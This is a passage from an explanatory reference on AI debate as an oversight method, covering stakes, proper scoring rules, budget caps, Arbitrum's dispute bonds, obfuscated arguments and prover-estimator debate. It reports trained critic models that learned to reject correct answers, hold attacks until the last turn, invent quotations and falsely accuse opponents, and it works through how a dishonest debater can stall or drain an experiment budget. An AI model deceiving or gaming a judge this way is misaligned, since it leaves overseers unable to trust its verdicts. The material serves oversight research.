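Two debaters may agree on a result because both answers imply it, in which case seeing it would not help the judge. Otherwise, only one answer implies it, and the debater defending the other answer has conceded the point. Because the game is zero-sum, a debater would not accept a false result that hurt her case if she could easily prove it false.

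This rule removes Bob's audit of reference formatting. Suppose he predicts, correctly, that the method makes references tidier. Ann accepts the prediction, since tidy references don't show whether the publications exist, and the judge still has all 100 units. Bob could create a disagreement by predicting that the references will get messier, but he would expect to lose his stake. He could also predict something neither of them knows, such as which of two citation styles the model will use more often. Ann can accept that too, because her case doesn't depend on it.

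The debaters may, however, agree on something false. Two copies of one model have the same blind spots, and if both wrongly expect the same result, the judge never finds out, because this rule skips experiments when the debaters agree on the outcome. A designer could have the judge run such an experiment anyway in, say, one debate out of twenty, and take a stake from both debaters if the prediction fails. Predictions also have to be exact, because if Bob predicts that citations will "improve noticeably", he can argue afterwards that almost any result confirms it.

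### The stake that would deter Bob

Since the audit no longer works, Bob turns to the weak version of the decisive test, which uses 45 units and points to the true answer 55% of the time. He and Ann predict different results for this test because it measures what they disagree about. Assume that the judge rightly considers one such result too weak for a verdict and declares a draw, and that nobody receives a lost stake, S. The results below are this reference's own calculations.

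Suppose first that only the requester has to stake an amount S. Bob's prediction fails 55% of the time, so stalling gets him −0.55S on average. If he lets Ann request the decisive test, he expects −0.8 and stakes nothing. Stalling is worse for him if S is above 0.8/0.55, or about 1.45. Ann expects 0.8 − 0.1S from her own test, which is better than a draw if S is below 8. Any stake between 1.45 and 8 therefore deters Bob from stalling without deterring Ann from requesting her test. If the judge followed the weak result instead of declaring a draw, Bob would expect −0.1 − 0.55S from stalling, and a stake of about 1.27 would be enough to deter him.

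The vanishing fee failed because Bob's stall used less of the budget than Ann's test. A stake avoids this problem because it depends on how often predictions fail, not on how much of the budget the tests use. When only the requester stakes, some stake will deter Bob without deterring Ann as long as her prediction fails less often than his. But the designer has to choose the amount without knowing how accurate the honest debater's test will be. At a stake of 1.45, Ann would rather take a draw than request a test that is right less than 71% of the time. That stake also exceeds the reward of 1 for winning, so training would teach debaters at least as much about forecasting experiments as about arguing.

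Making both debaters stake whenever their predictions differ gives Bob more reason to stall, though it may seem fairer. He would now lose his stake nine times in ten on the decisive test, for an expected reward of −0.8 − 0.9S, while stalling with the weak test would still give him −0.55S. He therefore prefers the weak test however large the stake is.

The stake can give Bob a reason to concede, which gets him −1 and puts no stake at risk. Conceding beats stalling only when 0.55S is more than 1, so the stake S has to be above about 1.82. If Bob stalls anyway at that level, Ann's correct prediction about the method fails 45% of the time through noise alone, and she loses about 0.82 on average in a debate that ends in a draw. In experiments that forbid a debater to concede, no stake applied to both debaters would stop Bob from stalling.

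Instead of contesting the weak test, Ann can accept Bob's prediction and let the judge treat the result as if it had gone his way. This lowers an undecided judge's confidence in her answer only to 45%, and the judge can still run the decisive test. A result in her favour would then raise that confidence to 88%. Bob would need eleven such concessions to cancel one decisive result.

This reply works only if the judge knows how weak the test is. If Bob has convinced the judge that the test is right 95% of the time, accepting his prediction would lower the judge's confidence in Ann's answer to 5%, and even a decisive result in her favour would then raise it only to 32%. Ann would therefore have to contest the prediction and risk the stake.

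### Stakes that go to the opponent

Passing a lost stake to the opponent keeps the game zero-sum and compensates Ann for some of the noise. But if both debaters stake S, Bob collects Ann's stake when noise makes the test come out his way. On the weak test he loses S 55% of the time and gains S 45% of the time, so he loses only 0.1S on average. Conceding is better for him only if S is above 10.

Bob can do even better with a test whose result depends only on chance. Suppose he proposes to train the model twice with different random settings and predicts which copy will invent more citations. If Ann predicts the other copy, each of them wins the other's stake half the time. Bob loses nothing on average, whatever the stake, and the judge no longer has the money for the decisive test.

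The table gives the smallest stake that makes each stall worse for Bob than his best alternative. That alternative is to face the decisive test if only the requester stakes, and to concede if both do. The figures apply when Ann contests his prediction and the debate ends in a draw.

| Who stakes | Where a lost stake goes | Stake that deters the 55% test | Stake that deters a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
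| Requester | Nobody | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| Requester | Opponent | 1.23 | 1.33 |
| Both | Nobody | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Both | Opponent | 10 | None |

### Forecasts instead of bets

A bet on one of two results doesn't show how sure the debater is. Bob can bet on a coin toss as easily as Ann can bet on the decisive test, and the judge sees only two opposing predictions in each case. The judge would learn more by asking the debaters for probabilities and scoring them.

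A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the actual result into a reward or penalty. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The quadratic score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is a common example. If a debater forecasts a result with probability q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the result occurs and q² when it doesn't. The penalty for a 90% forecast is therefore 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it fails.

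This score is proper. If the true probability is b, a forecast of q has an expected penalty of b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q², which simplifies to (q − b)² + b(1 − b). The second term comes from unavoidable noise and doesn't depend on the forecast. The first is zero only when q equals b, so overstating or understating the probability increases the expected penalty.

Suppose each debater forecasts the probability that a test will favour Ann, assuming its own answer is true. For the decisive test, Ann says 90% and Bob says 10%. For the weak test, the honest forecasts are 55% and 45%, and for a coin toss both are 50%. Dividing Ann's forecast by Bob's gives the likelihood ratio of a result in her favour: 9 for the decisive test, 1.22 for the weak one and 1 for the coin toss. The judge can therefore see, before running any test, that the coin toss would provide no evidence and the weak test very little.

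Bob can make the weak test look better by forecasting only a 10% chance that it will favour Ann. The true chance is 55%, so the avoidable part of his penalty rises from 0.01 to about 0.20. His forecast also makes a result for Ann stronger evidence against him. After such a result, the judge should multiply the odds on her answer by 0.55/0.10, or 5.5. A result for Bob would multiply the odds on his answer by only 0.90/0.45, or 2.

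The score can also protect Ann from noise. Suppose each debater pays the opponent a fixed multiple, K, of its own penalty. The noise term b(1 − b) is the same for both, so it cancels, and the average net payment depends on whose forecast was further from the true probability. If Ann forecasts the true probability, she can't lose on average, however noisy the test is. When she says 50% for a coin toss and Bob says 90%, he pays her 0.16K on average, whereas with simple bets he would have paid nothing.

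If Bob also predicts 50%, he forfeits nothing here either. A scoring rule only reveals the coin toss, and the judge still has to refuse it.

Bob can also use a cautious forecast to attack Ann's test. When she proposes the decisive test, he could say that training runs vary so much that a result in her favour is 50% likely even if his answer is true. Forecasting 50% instead of 10% cuts the avoidable part of his penalty from 0.64 to 0.16. If an undecided judge relies on his figure, a result in Ann's favour has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and leaves the judge 64% sure of her answer.

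No single result can prove Bob's forecast wrong, because he was predicting what would happen if the method worked, and it doesn't. Ann can give her own estimate for that case, but nobody can score hers either. Records of similar tests would help, but few exist for a new training method.

### Critics that learn to attack correct answers

Requiring staked predictions could also discourage false objections. In the fee example, Bob raised five objections to the decisive test and left Ann to pay for checking them. If he had to predict the result of each check and put up a stake, he would want to drop the objections he knew to be false. Even a stake of 0.1 per objection would help. If checks are right 90% of the time, he would lose 0.45 on average by raising five false objections.

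Training experiments suggest that critics learn to raise false objections when they are not penalised for it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its results with a July 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, which trained debaters by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. One copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open language model, proposed a solution, and another criticised it. The judge was either the same Qwen model or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. It decided after one critique or, in a longer protocol, after the proposer had answered the critique and the critic had replied.

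The researchers compared both protocols with two ways of training the proposer alone. One rewarded it for convincing the judge and the other for matching the answer key. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weaker judge, debate training did better than training against the judge alone but worse than training on the answer key. With the stronger judge, which could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, the four methods were hard to tell apart.

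Meanwhile, in the longer protocol with the weaker judge, verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. In the longer protocol, it often first said that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

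The published curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers call them preliminary. They attribute the problem to the critic earning its reward only when the judge rejects a solution, and to the critic speaking last. They suggest either simultaneous closing statements or a large penalty for the critic if the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious. They have tested neither, and say they don't know whether such patches would make debate robust or just move the problem elsewhere.

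Google DeepMind's own training runs, which used stronger models and harder problems, support the first part of this diagnosis. The critic's reward was 1 minus the proposer's. In one version, the researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. In another, they instructed it to make the strongest case against every solution. In both versions, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. Instructions to be honest had no lasting effect, so the reward itself would probably have to penalise false objections.

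Whether critics need such a penalty is open to dispute. In their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind researchers say they plan to deploy only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and accept that it may lie if this makes the first answers better. The proposer's rising accuracy in the Wells study is consistent with this view. But in both projects, a false objection used up only the judge's attention. With an experiment budget, it can also use up the units needed for the decisive test. A better first answer doesn't help if the judge can no longer find out whether it is true.

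The critic in these debates may already lose a little credibility when it withdraws a claim. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested debate in 2026 by generating many arguments and selecting those that did best with the judge. Its critics, which had no private space to think, often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the group reports, the judge was suspicious of the real flaw too. This is an informal stake, but the judge decides how much trust to withdraw, and a critic that never admits a mistake may lose none. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* finds that debate helps only when the judge tries to verify the critic's position instead of summarising it as testimony.

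### Penalties for invented flaws outside debate

A penalty for spurious criticism has worked in a related setting. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to grade mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the model was rewarded for how close its grade was to an expert's. It could then earn the full reward for grading a bad proof correctly, even if it cited flaws that did not exist.

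The team therefore trained a second model, a "meta-verifier", to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the grade. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a grader that invented flaws could lose all its reward for a correct grade. The average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier also measured this quality, so part of the gain could come from the grader learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

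*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a similar reward to train a verifier for advanced proofs. Its final system runs eight independent checks on a proof and accepts it only if it passes all eight. The system scored 82.1 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, well above the score of a strong general-purpose model.

Both graders earned their reward by agreeing with experts. A critic in debate earns its reward by getting solutions rejected, so a penalty in debate would have to outweigh that incentive. Checking an objection to a proof also takes only more reading, whereas checking Bob's claim that the library catalogue misses real publications takes 8 units of the budget.

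### Forfeited deposits on a blockchain

People already use forfeitable deposits, involving large sums of money, to settle disputes about computations. Arbitrum One is a network that processes transactions separately from the Ethereum blockchain and reports the outcome to Ethereum about once an hour. Ethereum doesn't repeat the computation to check these reports, called assertions, but allows about seven days for objections. Anyone who posts an assertion must lock up a deposit, or bond, and loses it if the assertion proves false.

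When two assertions conflict, the participants repeatedly halve the disputed portion, as in the prime-number example, until they reach a single step that Ethereum can check by itself.

The engineers who designed the current dispute protocol faced attacks like Bob's. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes a delay attack, in which somebody keeps a dispute going for a very large number of moves, and a resource exhaustion attack, in which honest participants run out of money or computing power before they can win. The second can succeed even if the rules would have repaid them all at the end.

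Deposits alone didn't prevent a delay attack on Arbitrum's earlier protocol. One attacker would back a false assertion while the others backed the true one. The attackers would then challenge each other first, and those on the true side would lose on purpose, as slowly as the rules allowed. N attackers could delay the outcome by about 2N challenge periods of roughly a week each, at a cost of N deposits. Ten attackers could hold up withdrawals for about twenty weeks. Because of this risk, Arbitrum let only an approved group take part.

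BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay) prevents the attack by making participants commit to every intermediate state of the computation as well as the final one. A true assertion then has only one correct next move at each stage, so nobody can defeat it by defending it badly, and any honest participant can continue a defence that somebody else has abandoned. All disputes run at the same time, and the protocol finishes within two challenge periods however many false assertions there are.

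According to Arbitrum's guide to the economics of disputes, a last-moment challenge can extend users' wait for a withdrawal from seven days to at most 14. Arbitrum's list of advantages and drawbacks gives the cap as about 12.8 days. The tradeoff for this cap is that the honest side's costs grow in proportion to the number of false assertions. These costs grow much more slowly in Cartesi, a rival protocol that holds a knockout tournament, but Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false assertions could keep even its simplest version running for at least five weeks.

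### How Arbitrum sets its bonds

Arbitrum bases the main bond on the harm a delay would do to everyone else. In October 2024, users had about $3.4 billion on the network. If they could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, delaying all withdrawals by a week would have cost them about $3.27 million. Arbitrum therefore recommended a bond of more than $3.7 million and settled on 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency, worth about $9 million at the price the guide uses.

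Opening a more detailed stage of a dispute requires a further bond of 555 ETH, and the most detailed stage requires 79 ETH. The bonds shrink from stage to stage because an attacker who posts several false claims at one stage can force the defenders to post as many bonds at the next. If each bond is several times larger than the next stage's bond, the attacker still pays more than the defenders. With these amounts and very high transaction costs, an attacker must spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would be safer but would require an opening bond of about a million ETH.

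In debate, the equivalent would be to set Bob's stake by what his request prevents instead of by how much of the budget it uses. A 41-unit request that leaves too little budget for the decisive test does far more harm than a 10-unit request that leaves enough. To set stakes this way, though, the judge would need to know which test is decisive.

Honest participants get their bonds back, and the Arbitrum Foundation repays their transaction costs. As a reward, they share 1% of the money the attackers forfeit. The rest goes to an address that Arbitrum's governing body controls. The designers didn't want to give honest participants all of it, because they might waste resources racing each other to make the same winning move.

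Arbitrum's guide to reimbursing bonds describes an attacker who posts a claim that has no bearing on the outcome. If no honest participant contests it, the attacker gets the bond back and breaks even. If uncontested claims earned any more than that, the attacker could profit. Debate would have the same problem if debaters earned something for every correct prediction. Bob could collect rewards for predicting that the model's references will be in alphabetical order, so a prediction both debaters agree on should earn nothing.

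### When honest debaters lose their stakes

BoLD can demand such large bonds because its disputes are about deterministic computations. Anyone who runs the same program on the same data gets the same result, so an honest participant who follows the rules always wins the final check. Posting the bond ties up money for a while, though participants can pool their funds, and honest participants can't lose it through bad luck. A larger bond therefore hurts attackers far more than defenders.

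Experiments don't guarantee that an honest debater will keep her stake. Ann can be right about the method and predict the decisive test correctly, yet still lose her stake one time in ten. If only the debater who requests the test puts up a stake, a stake of 10 would give Ann an expected payoff of −0.2 from the test, so she would accept a draw instead. Copying Arbitrum by making stakes enormous would therefore deter honest debaters as well as dishonest ones.

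A margin of error meant to protect Ann would help Bob more. With this margin, the judge would count a prediction as failed only if the result clearly contradicts it, and would return both stakes if the result is unclear. Bob benefits more because his test is the one that usually gives an unclear result. Suppose that the weak test is unclear 80% of the time, clearly favours Ann 12% of the time and clearly favours Bob 8% of the time. If only the requester stakes and lost stakes vanish, Bob now loses his stake in only 12% of cases, and deterring him would take a stake of about 6.7 instead of 1.45.

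The judge could instead take the requester's stake whenever the result is unclear. Bob would then lose it 92% of the time, and a stake of about 0.87 would be enough. This rule gives debaters a reason to request tests with enough power to give a clear answer. But Ann would also lose her stake somewhat more often, and she would have to be careful with pilot studies and other small tests that are useful mainly as preparation.

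## Limits on turns, tests and time

Fees and stakes deter Bob only if the designer sets them at a suitable level, which depends on how accurate the honest debater's test is. The designer can set a cap without estimating that accuracy, by announcing how many turns, tests, units of budget or days a debate may use. The judge then refuses anything beyond the cap.

The results for Ann and Bob below are again this reference's own calculations. Unless otherwise noted, they assume that the decisive test is the only informative one available, Bob makes the first request, and the judge declares a draw if the question stays open.

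### Four caps on Ann and Bob

A cap on turns keeps a debate from going on indefinitely, but it doesn't stop Bob from requesting his 45-unit audit, which takes only one turn. The cap can even help him. Suppose each side has five turns, and Bob uses one of his to raise the five objections to the decisive test. If Ann needs a turn to answer each objection, she has none left to request the test.

A cap on the number of tests stops Bob from requesting nine small ones. If each side may request one test, a 5-unit request from Bob leaves 95 units. But he can still block Ann's test with a single 45-unit request. Allowing only one test in the whole debate would be worse, because Bob could use it up with a 5-unit request. Kovařík and Carey's model avoids this because a rule selects its single experiment after the argument has ended.

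A cap on each side's spending protects Ann's share of the budget, but an equal split gives her only 50 units, ten fewer than her test needs. Letting her use whatever Bob leaves unspent doesn't help, since he can spend 41 of his 50 units and leave her with 59 in total. A cap that is the same for both debaters must be at least 60 to allow Ann's test and at most 40 to prevent Bob from blocking it. For a test that uses c units, both conditions can hold only if the budget is at least 2c, which here would be 120.

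An equal split works better if the judge can shorten the test. In the two-stage version, 50 units would cover the 45-unit training and a third of the look-ups. If all the errors came from checking too few citations, this shortened test would be right about 77% of the time.

The judge could also toss a coin to decide which debater gets 60 units and which gets 40. Ann could then run the decisive test in half the debates. Her average reward would be 0.4 and Bob's −0.4, so training would still favour honesty, but the other half of the debates would end without an answer.

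A cap on time lets Bob stall using less of the budget. Suppose the decisive test takes ten days and the judge has to decide within 14. Bob first requests a 5-unit test that takes five days. If the laboratory can run only one test at a time, that leaves nine days, too few for the decisive test, and Bob has used only a twentieth of the budget. If there is enough equipment, the judge can prevent this by running tests in parallel, as BoLD does with disputes to keep within its time limit. Giving each debater a separate seven-day clock would leave Ann three days short.

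### Simultaneous nominations

The judge could instead ask both debaters to nominate a test without seeing each other's choice, and then run the more valuable one first. Nobody gains by going first, and Ann can ask for the whole budget if she needs it. She nominates the decisive test and Bob nominates his audit. If the judge ranks them correctly, the decisive test runs and Bob expects −0.8.

This protection depends entirely on how the judge ranks the tests. If the judge picks the decisive test three times in four, Bob expects −0.6. If the judge can't tell the two tests apart, nominations work no better than tossing a coin for the first request.

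Bob can also nominate a test that is harder to rank. Suppose he nominates the 45-unit weak test, which is right 55% of the time, and the judge prefers it to the decisive test half the time. He then expects −0.45, which is better for him than the −0.6 from the audit, even though the weak test slightly favours Ann. The judge therefore still has to estimate what tests are worth, which raises the same difficulties as ranking requests by value.

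| Rule | Chance that the decisive test runs | Bob's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| One test per side | 0% | 0 |
| 50 units per side | 0% | 0 |
| 60 units for one side and 40 for the other, by coin toss | 50% | −0.4 |
| Nominations, with the audit ranked below the decisive test 75% of the time | 75% | −0.6 |
| Nominations, with the weak test ranked below the decisive test 50% of the time | 50% | −0.45 |

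### What caps did to the 2020 debates

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues used for their physics debates, an argument could contain two to four claims and at most 250 characters. Objections had a separate limit of 250 characters, and a depth limit ended the debate after a fixed number of rounds.

The team found that the character limits made ambiguity a serious problem. In a debate about a melting iceberg, "displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air inside it. The dishonest debater used one meaning to defend one step and the other to defend the next, and the honest debater didn't have enough space to explain the difference. The judge couldn't simply penalise ambiguity, because the limits made the honest debater ambiguous too. A strict limit on the length of test requests could have a similar effect. Bob might not say whether a misspelt title counts as an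 invented citation, then choose the meaning that suits him after seeing the result.

A reader's comment on the team's write-up describes a problem much closer to Bob's. In the version with two players on each side, if the rules allowed only one cross-examination per game, the dishonest team might use it as soon as possible so that the honest team couldn't. Cross-examining would also let a player's partner see more of the debate, which is another reason to do it. The reader was reasoning from incentives, and the team had not tested this version.

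Giving each side its own cross-examination would solve the reader's problem, because one side's cross-examination doesn't use up the other's. But a separate experiment budget protects Ann only if her share is enough to run the test she needs.

Barnes and Christiano later tried "recursion payments" instead of a cap on rounds. *Debate update* (2020) explains that a dishonest debater could keep asking the same question whenever it controlled where the debate went next, so the debate might never reach a claim the judge could decide. With recursion payments, the debaters say after each round whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends, and if both will, one of them is chosen at random to decide where it goes.

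A small payment might not stop Bob. At 0.05 a round, he would be willing to pay for up to 16 rounds to turn an expected −0.8 into a draw, so a judge who gives up after ten would still need a cap. Ann could also pay to steer some of the rounds herself, though.

### Limiting what the judge has to read

Theoretical work on debate usually limits how much the judge does but not how much the debaters write. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, one debater writes out every step of a long computation and the other points to a step it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. However long the computation is, the judge asks the oracle, the outside source in this theory, a constant number of questions.

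The method is "doubly efficient" because it also limits the honest debater's work. The original theory of debate allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. In this method, an honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem alone would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, where the human would have to read only a small, fixed number of sentences.

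In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count everything the judge reads, including the directions to the disputed step. They define the debate query complexity of a question as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the input and the debaters' messages combined, to be sure of deciding correctly. They prove that if a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough.

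A four-gate circuit shows how the proof works. Suppose the results of three checks are pass, fail and pass, written 1, 0 and 1, and the question is whether at least two passed. The true answer is 1 (yes). Bob says it is 0 and has to write down a value for every gate.

| Gate | What it computes | True value | Bob's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check 1 AND check 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Check 1 OR check 2 | 1 | 1 |
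| 3 | Check 3 AND gate 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (output) | Gate 1 OR gate 3 | 1 | 0 |

Ann points to gate 3. There are four gates, so the judge reads two bits to identify it. The judge then reads Bob's value for gate 3 and its two inputs, check 3 and gate 2. Both inputs are 1, so an AND gate should give 1, but Bob wrote 0 and loses. The judge has read five bits, which is log₂(4) + 3.

Bob could put the false value somewhere else, but Ann would point there instead. If he wrote only true values, the output would be 1 and Ann would point to the output. If the true answer had been 0, every gate would have passed the check and Ann would have had nothing to point to.

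A judge could settle this small case faster by reading the three checks. Debate saves reading on larger circuits, where a judge needs only about 23 bits for a million gates. The judge can't read much less than this. If the answer depends on every bit of an input, the number of bits the judge reads must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the input's length, or about 20 for a million bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most a few bits.

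These results also suggest that limiting the length of a debate can force the judge to read more. In another protocol from the same paper, the debaters take turns tracing a path through the circuit, from the output to a single input. They write much less, but the judge reads the whole path. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge would read about 1,000 bits instead of 23.

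### Obfuscated arguments

In the four-gate example, Ann wins because she can find the false gate. The theory of debate query complexity assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always do this. Barnes and Christiano found that human debaters often could not. In an obfuscated argument, both sides know there is a mistake but not where it is.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. The honest debater says the number has prime factors and proves it with a standard test that doesn't reveal them. The dishonest debater says there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can reply that the honest proof must also contain a mistake. Whichever argument the judge checks, almost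 every step is correct.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because an honest debater could probably explain why factoring is so much harder than checking a proof. But they found similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. A debater can build one by picking a sub-claim that sounds relevant, would help the false answer and has about an even chance of being true, then repeating this many times. The judge could catch the mistake by checking enough steps, but a judge able to check that many could have both debaters write out their whole arguments and check them without a debate.

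When a debate includes experiments, an obfuscated argument can also use up the budget. Suppose Bob says the training method works because of 40 small effects, each of which takes a 5-unit test to check. One of the effects doesn't exist, but neither debater knows which. Even if every test is perfectly accurate, the budget covers only 20 of them, so the judge will find the missing effect only half the time. Ann should therefore ask for the decisive test, which directly measures whether the method works, instead of tests of Bob's explanation.

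### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes the honest debater's task for conclusions that have no direct test. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only gives a probability that each sub-claim is true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim until the last round, when a human judge decides.

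The prover gains only if it correctly identifies an error in the estimates. Suppose Bob is the prover and one of his four sub-claims is false, but nobody knows which. Ann gives each a 1/4 chance of being false. Bob will probably pick a true one, but her estimate for it is off by only 1/4, so he earns little. If he does the same in the next two rounds, the error falls to about 1/16 and then 1/64, so he can no longer win by making a flaw impossible to find.

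The paper proves that an honest estimator can do this on average over many questions, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated, with an amount of computation that depends on the prover's. However, the bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in a round. That factor is 64 for two sub-claims but about a billion for ten, so each round must have few sub-claims.

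Irving makes a related claim in a forum comment about another theoretical protocol, which he calls the pointer version. Two provers compete, and he says a malicious one "can't force an honest prover to do significantly more work" than an honest debate would require. The provers may still have to do an unlimited amount of work to prepare. The comment is about computation and doesn't mention experiments, so it doesn't rule out a malicious prover making an honest one pay for tests.

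### The stability condition

Prover-estimator debate makes it harder for an honest prover to win. Suppose Ann is now the prover and claims that the decisive test is reliable, which is true only if all five of Bob's objections are wrong. Bob, as the estimator, gives each objection a 10% chance of being right and says that at most one is right, so the chance that any of them is right adds up to 50%. Ann can contest only one estimate, which is off by only 10 percentage points.

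The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Ann's argument has ρ = 5, because five doubts of 0.1 can add up to 0.5. A chain of a hundred steps that must all be correct would have ρ = 100.

An argument that rests on many separate pieces of evidence can do better. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the published studies find that a drug works. A critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who joined the paper found the mistake, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

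The protocol rejects a true claim if the only available argument for it is unstable. It still rejects false claims, because the honest estimator doesn't need stability. The honest prover also has to know the answers to all its sub-claims.

Even a stable argument may earn the honest prover very little. The theorem guarantees a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1/256, and training would need on the order of 64 debates to get a useful signal. If each debate ended with a 60-unit test, the tests would use 3,840 units.

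### What the theorems leave out

These theorems count every query the same, however much of the budget it uses. In the four-gate example, check 3 returns one bit whether it takes 5 units or 120. Checks 1 and 2 disagree, so the answer depends on check 3. If the judge doesn't have the budget to run it, no protocol will help.

The circuit proof limits how many experiments the judge needs. The directions and the debater's own value are already in the transcript, so at most two of the bits the judge reads can be new facts about the world. The budget must then cover the two most resource-intensive experiments that any gate uses. If each takes 60 units, a budget of 100 isn't enough, even though the judge reads only a few bits.

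Noisy results take much more work to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend doubly-efficient debate to an oracle whose answers vary. In their example, a researcher wants to use published studies to find out whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater leaves out a study and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would find a serious flaw in it. If the opponent objects, the judge asks a number of raters and compares their answers with the prediction.

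The number of queries doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but it grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final answer responds to changes in the oracle's probabilities. The constant in the published protocol is so large that the judge would draw nearly 20 million samples even with K = 1. The researchers' computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. A practical protocol might need far fewer samples, but Ann and Bob's judge can't run the decisive test even twice.

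The debaters also need to know how the oracle would answer. In the theory, they can consult it themselves. In training, they would have to predict its answers, which may be reasonable for human judgements that resemble thousands of earlier ones, but a new training method has no such record. If neither debater can predict the test's result, the honest one can't tell which step of the opponent's argument is wrong, and the proof no longer applies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debate with only approximate knowledge of the oracle as an open problem.

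### Shorter debates in practice

Some evidence suggests that a cap on turns would do little harm to the judge's accuracy. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of language models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer, and a second copy of it, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

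For three of the pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the proposer, and for the other two it made almost no difference. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

The researchers then removed every speech after the critic's first one. For the three pairs that had benefited, the scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the full debates, and the verdicts agreed 94–99% of the time. One programming problem shows why a single objection could be enough. A program had to decide whether a tree with n points could have branch sizes that add up to s. The program accepted any s of at least n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The critic suggested testing n = 3 and s = 3, where the minimum is 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program, which it had accepted without the critic.

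This test was decisive and took little reasoning. Both the judge and the critic could see the whole program, and neither had to wait for an experiment. Elasky and colleagues also warn that they tested only five pairs and did not train the models to debate. Training might teach debaters to make better use of later rounds, but it might also teach them to save their attacks for the last turn, as the critic in the Wells study did.

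Competitive debating has rules against saving arguments in this way. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) describes American policy debate, in which teams of two argue for about 90 minutes. In high-school competitions, each speaker has eight minutes to build a case, followed by three minutes of cross-examination, and later has five minutes for a rebuttal. Speakers may not introduce new arguments in their rebuttals. Each team also has its own pool of preparation time, so neither can use up the other's.

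Applied to experiments, this rule would require both debaters to request all their tests before the judge spends any of the budget. The judge would then see Bob's nine small tests as a single 45-unit plan, and Bob couldn't add another request later to block the decisive test. But a result sometimes suggests a useful follow-up that nobody could have requested in advance. A former debater who commented on the post proposes a more flexible rule for arguments, under which a debater can make a new point after the first speech only if it responds directly to something new. The same rule could also work for tests.

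In policy debate, many speakers talk at about 300 words a minute to fit more arguments into their limited time. An AI debater with a word limit might develop a compressed style that a human judge can hardly follow. Two former debaters who replied to the post think we can learn more from human formats about how debate can fail than about how to make it work. One recalls that debaters spoke faster and used fashionable phrases because judges rewarded them for it.

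### True claims that need more tests

A cap also stops honest debaters from presenting evidence that is within the judge's budget. Suppose Ann relies on the nine small tests that are each right 70% of the time and together are as accurate as the decisive test. If each side may request only three tests, the majority result of Ann's three is right 78% of the time, and 85 units of the budget remain unspent. Raising the cap to nine would restore the accuracy, but it would also let Bob block a 60-unit test in another debate by requesting nine 5-unit tests.

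The designer could set a different cap for each question, but would need to know in advance how much evidence the true answer requires. Kovařík and Carey give the example of a statement that depends on N + 1 features, in a debate that allows each side N arguments. Their example shows that a cap can fail badly even when it is only slightly too low.

A cap on the number of tests affects broad claims most. Suppose the method works in all ten subjects the judge cares about, and a perfectly accurate test of each takes 5 units. The judge has enough budget for all ten tests, but a cap of five tests leaves half the subjects unchecked. A debater who denies such a claim needs to find only one failure.

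Letting the opponent choose the five subjects helps if the opponent knows where the method is likely to fail. Five passes would then be good evidence about the other five subjects, since the opponent would have picked any subject where it expected a failure. But if neither debater can predict the results, five tests would miss a single failing subject half the time.
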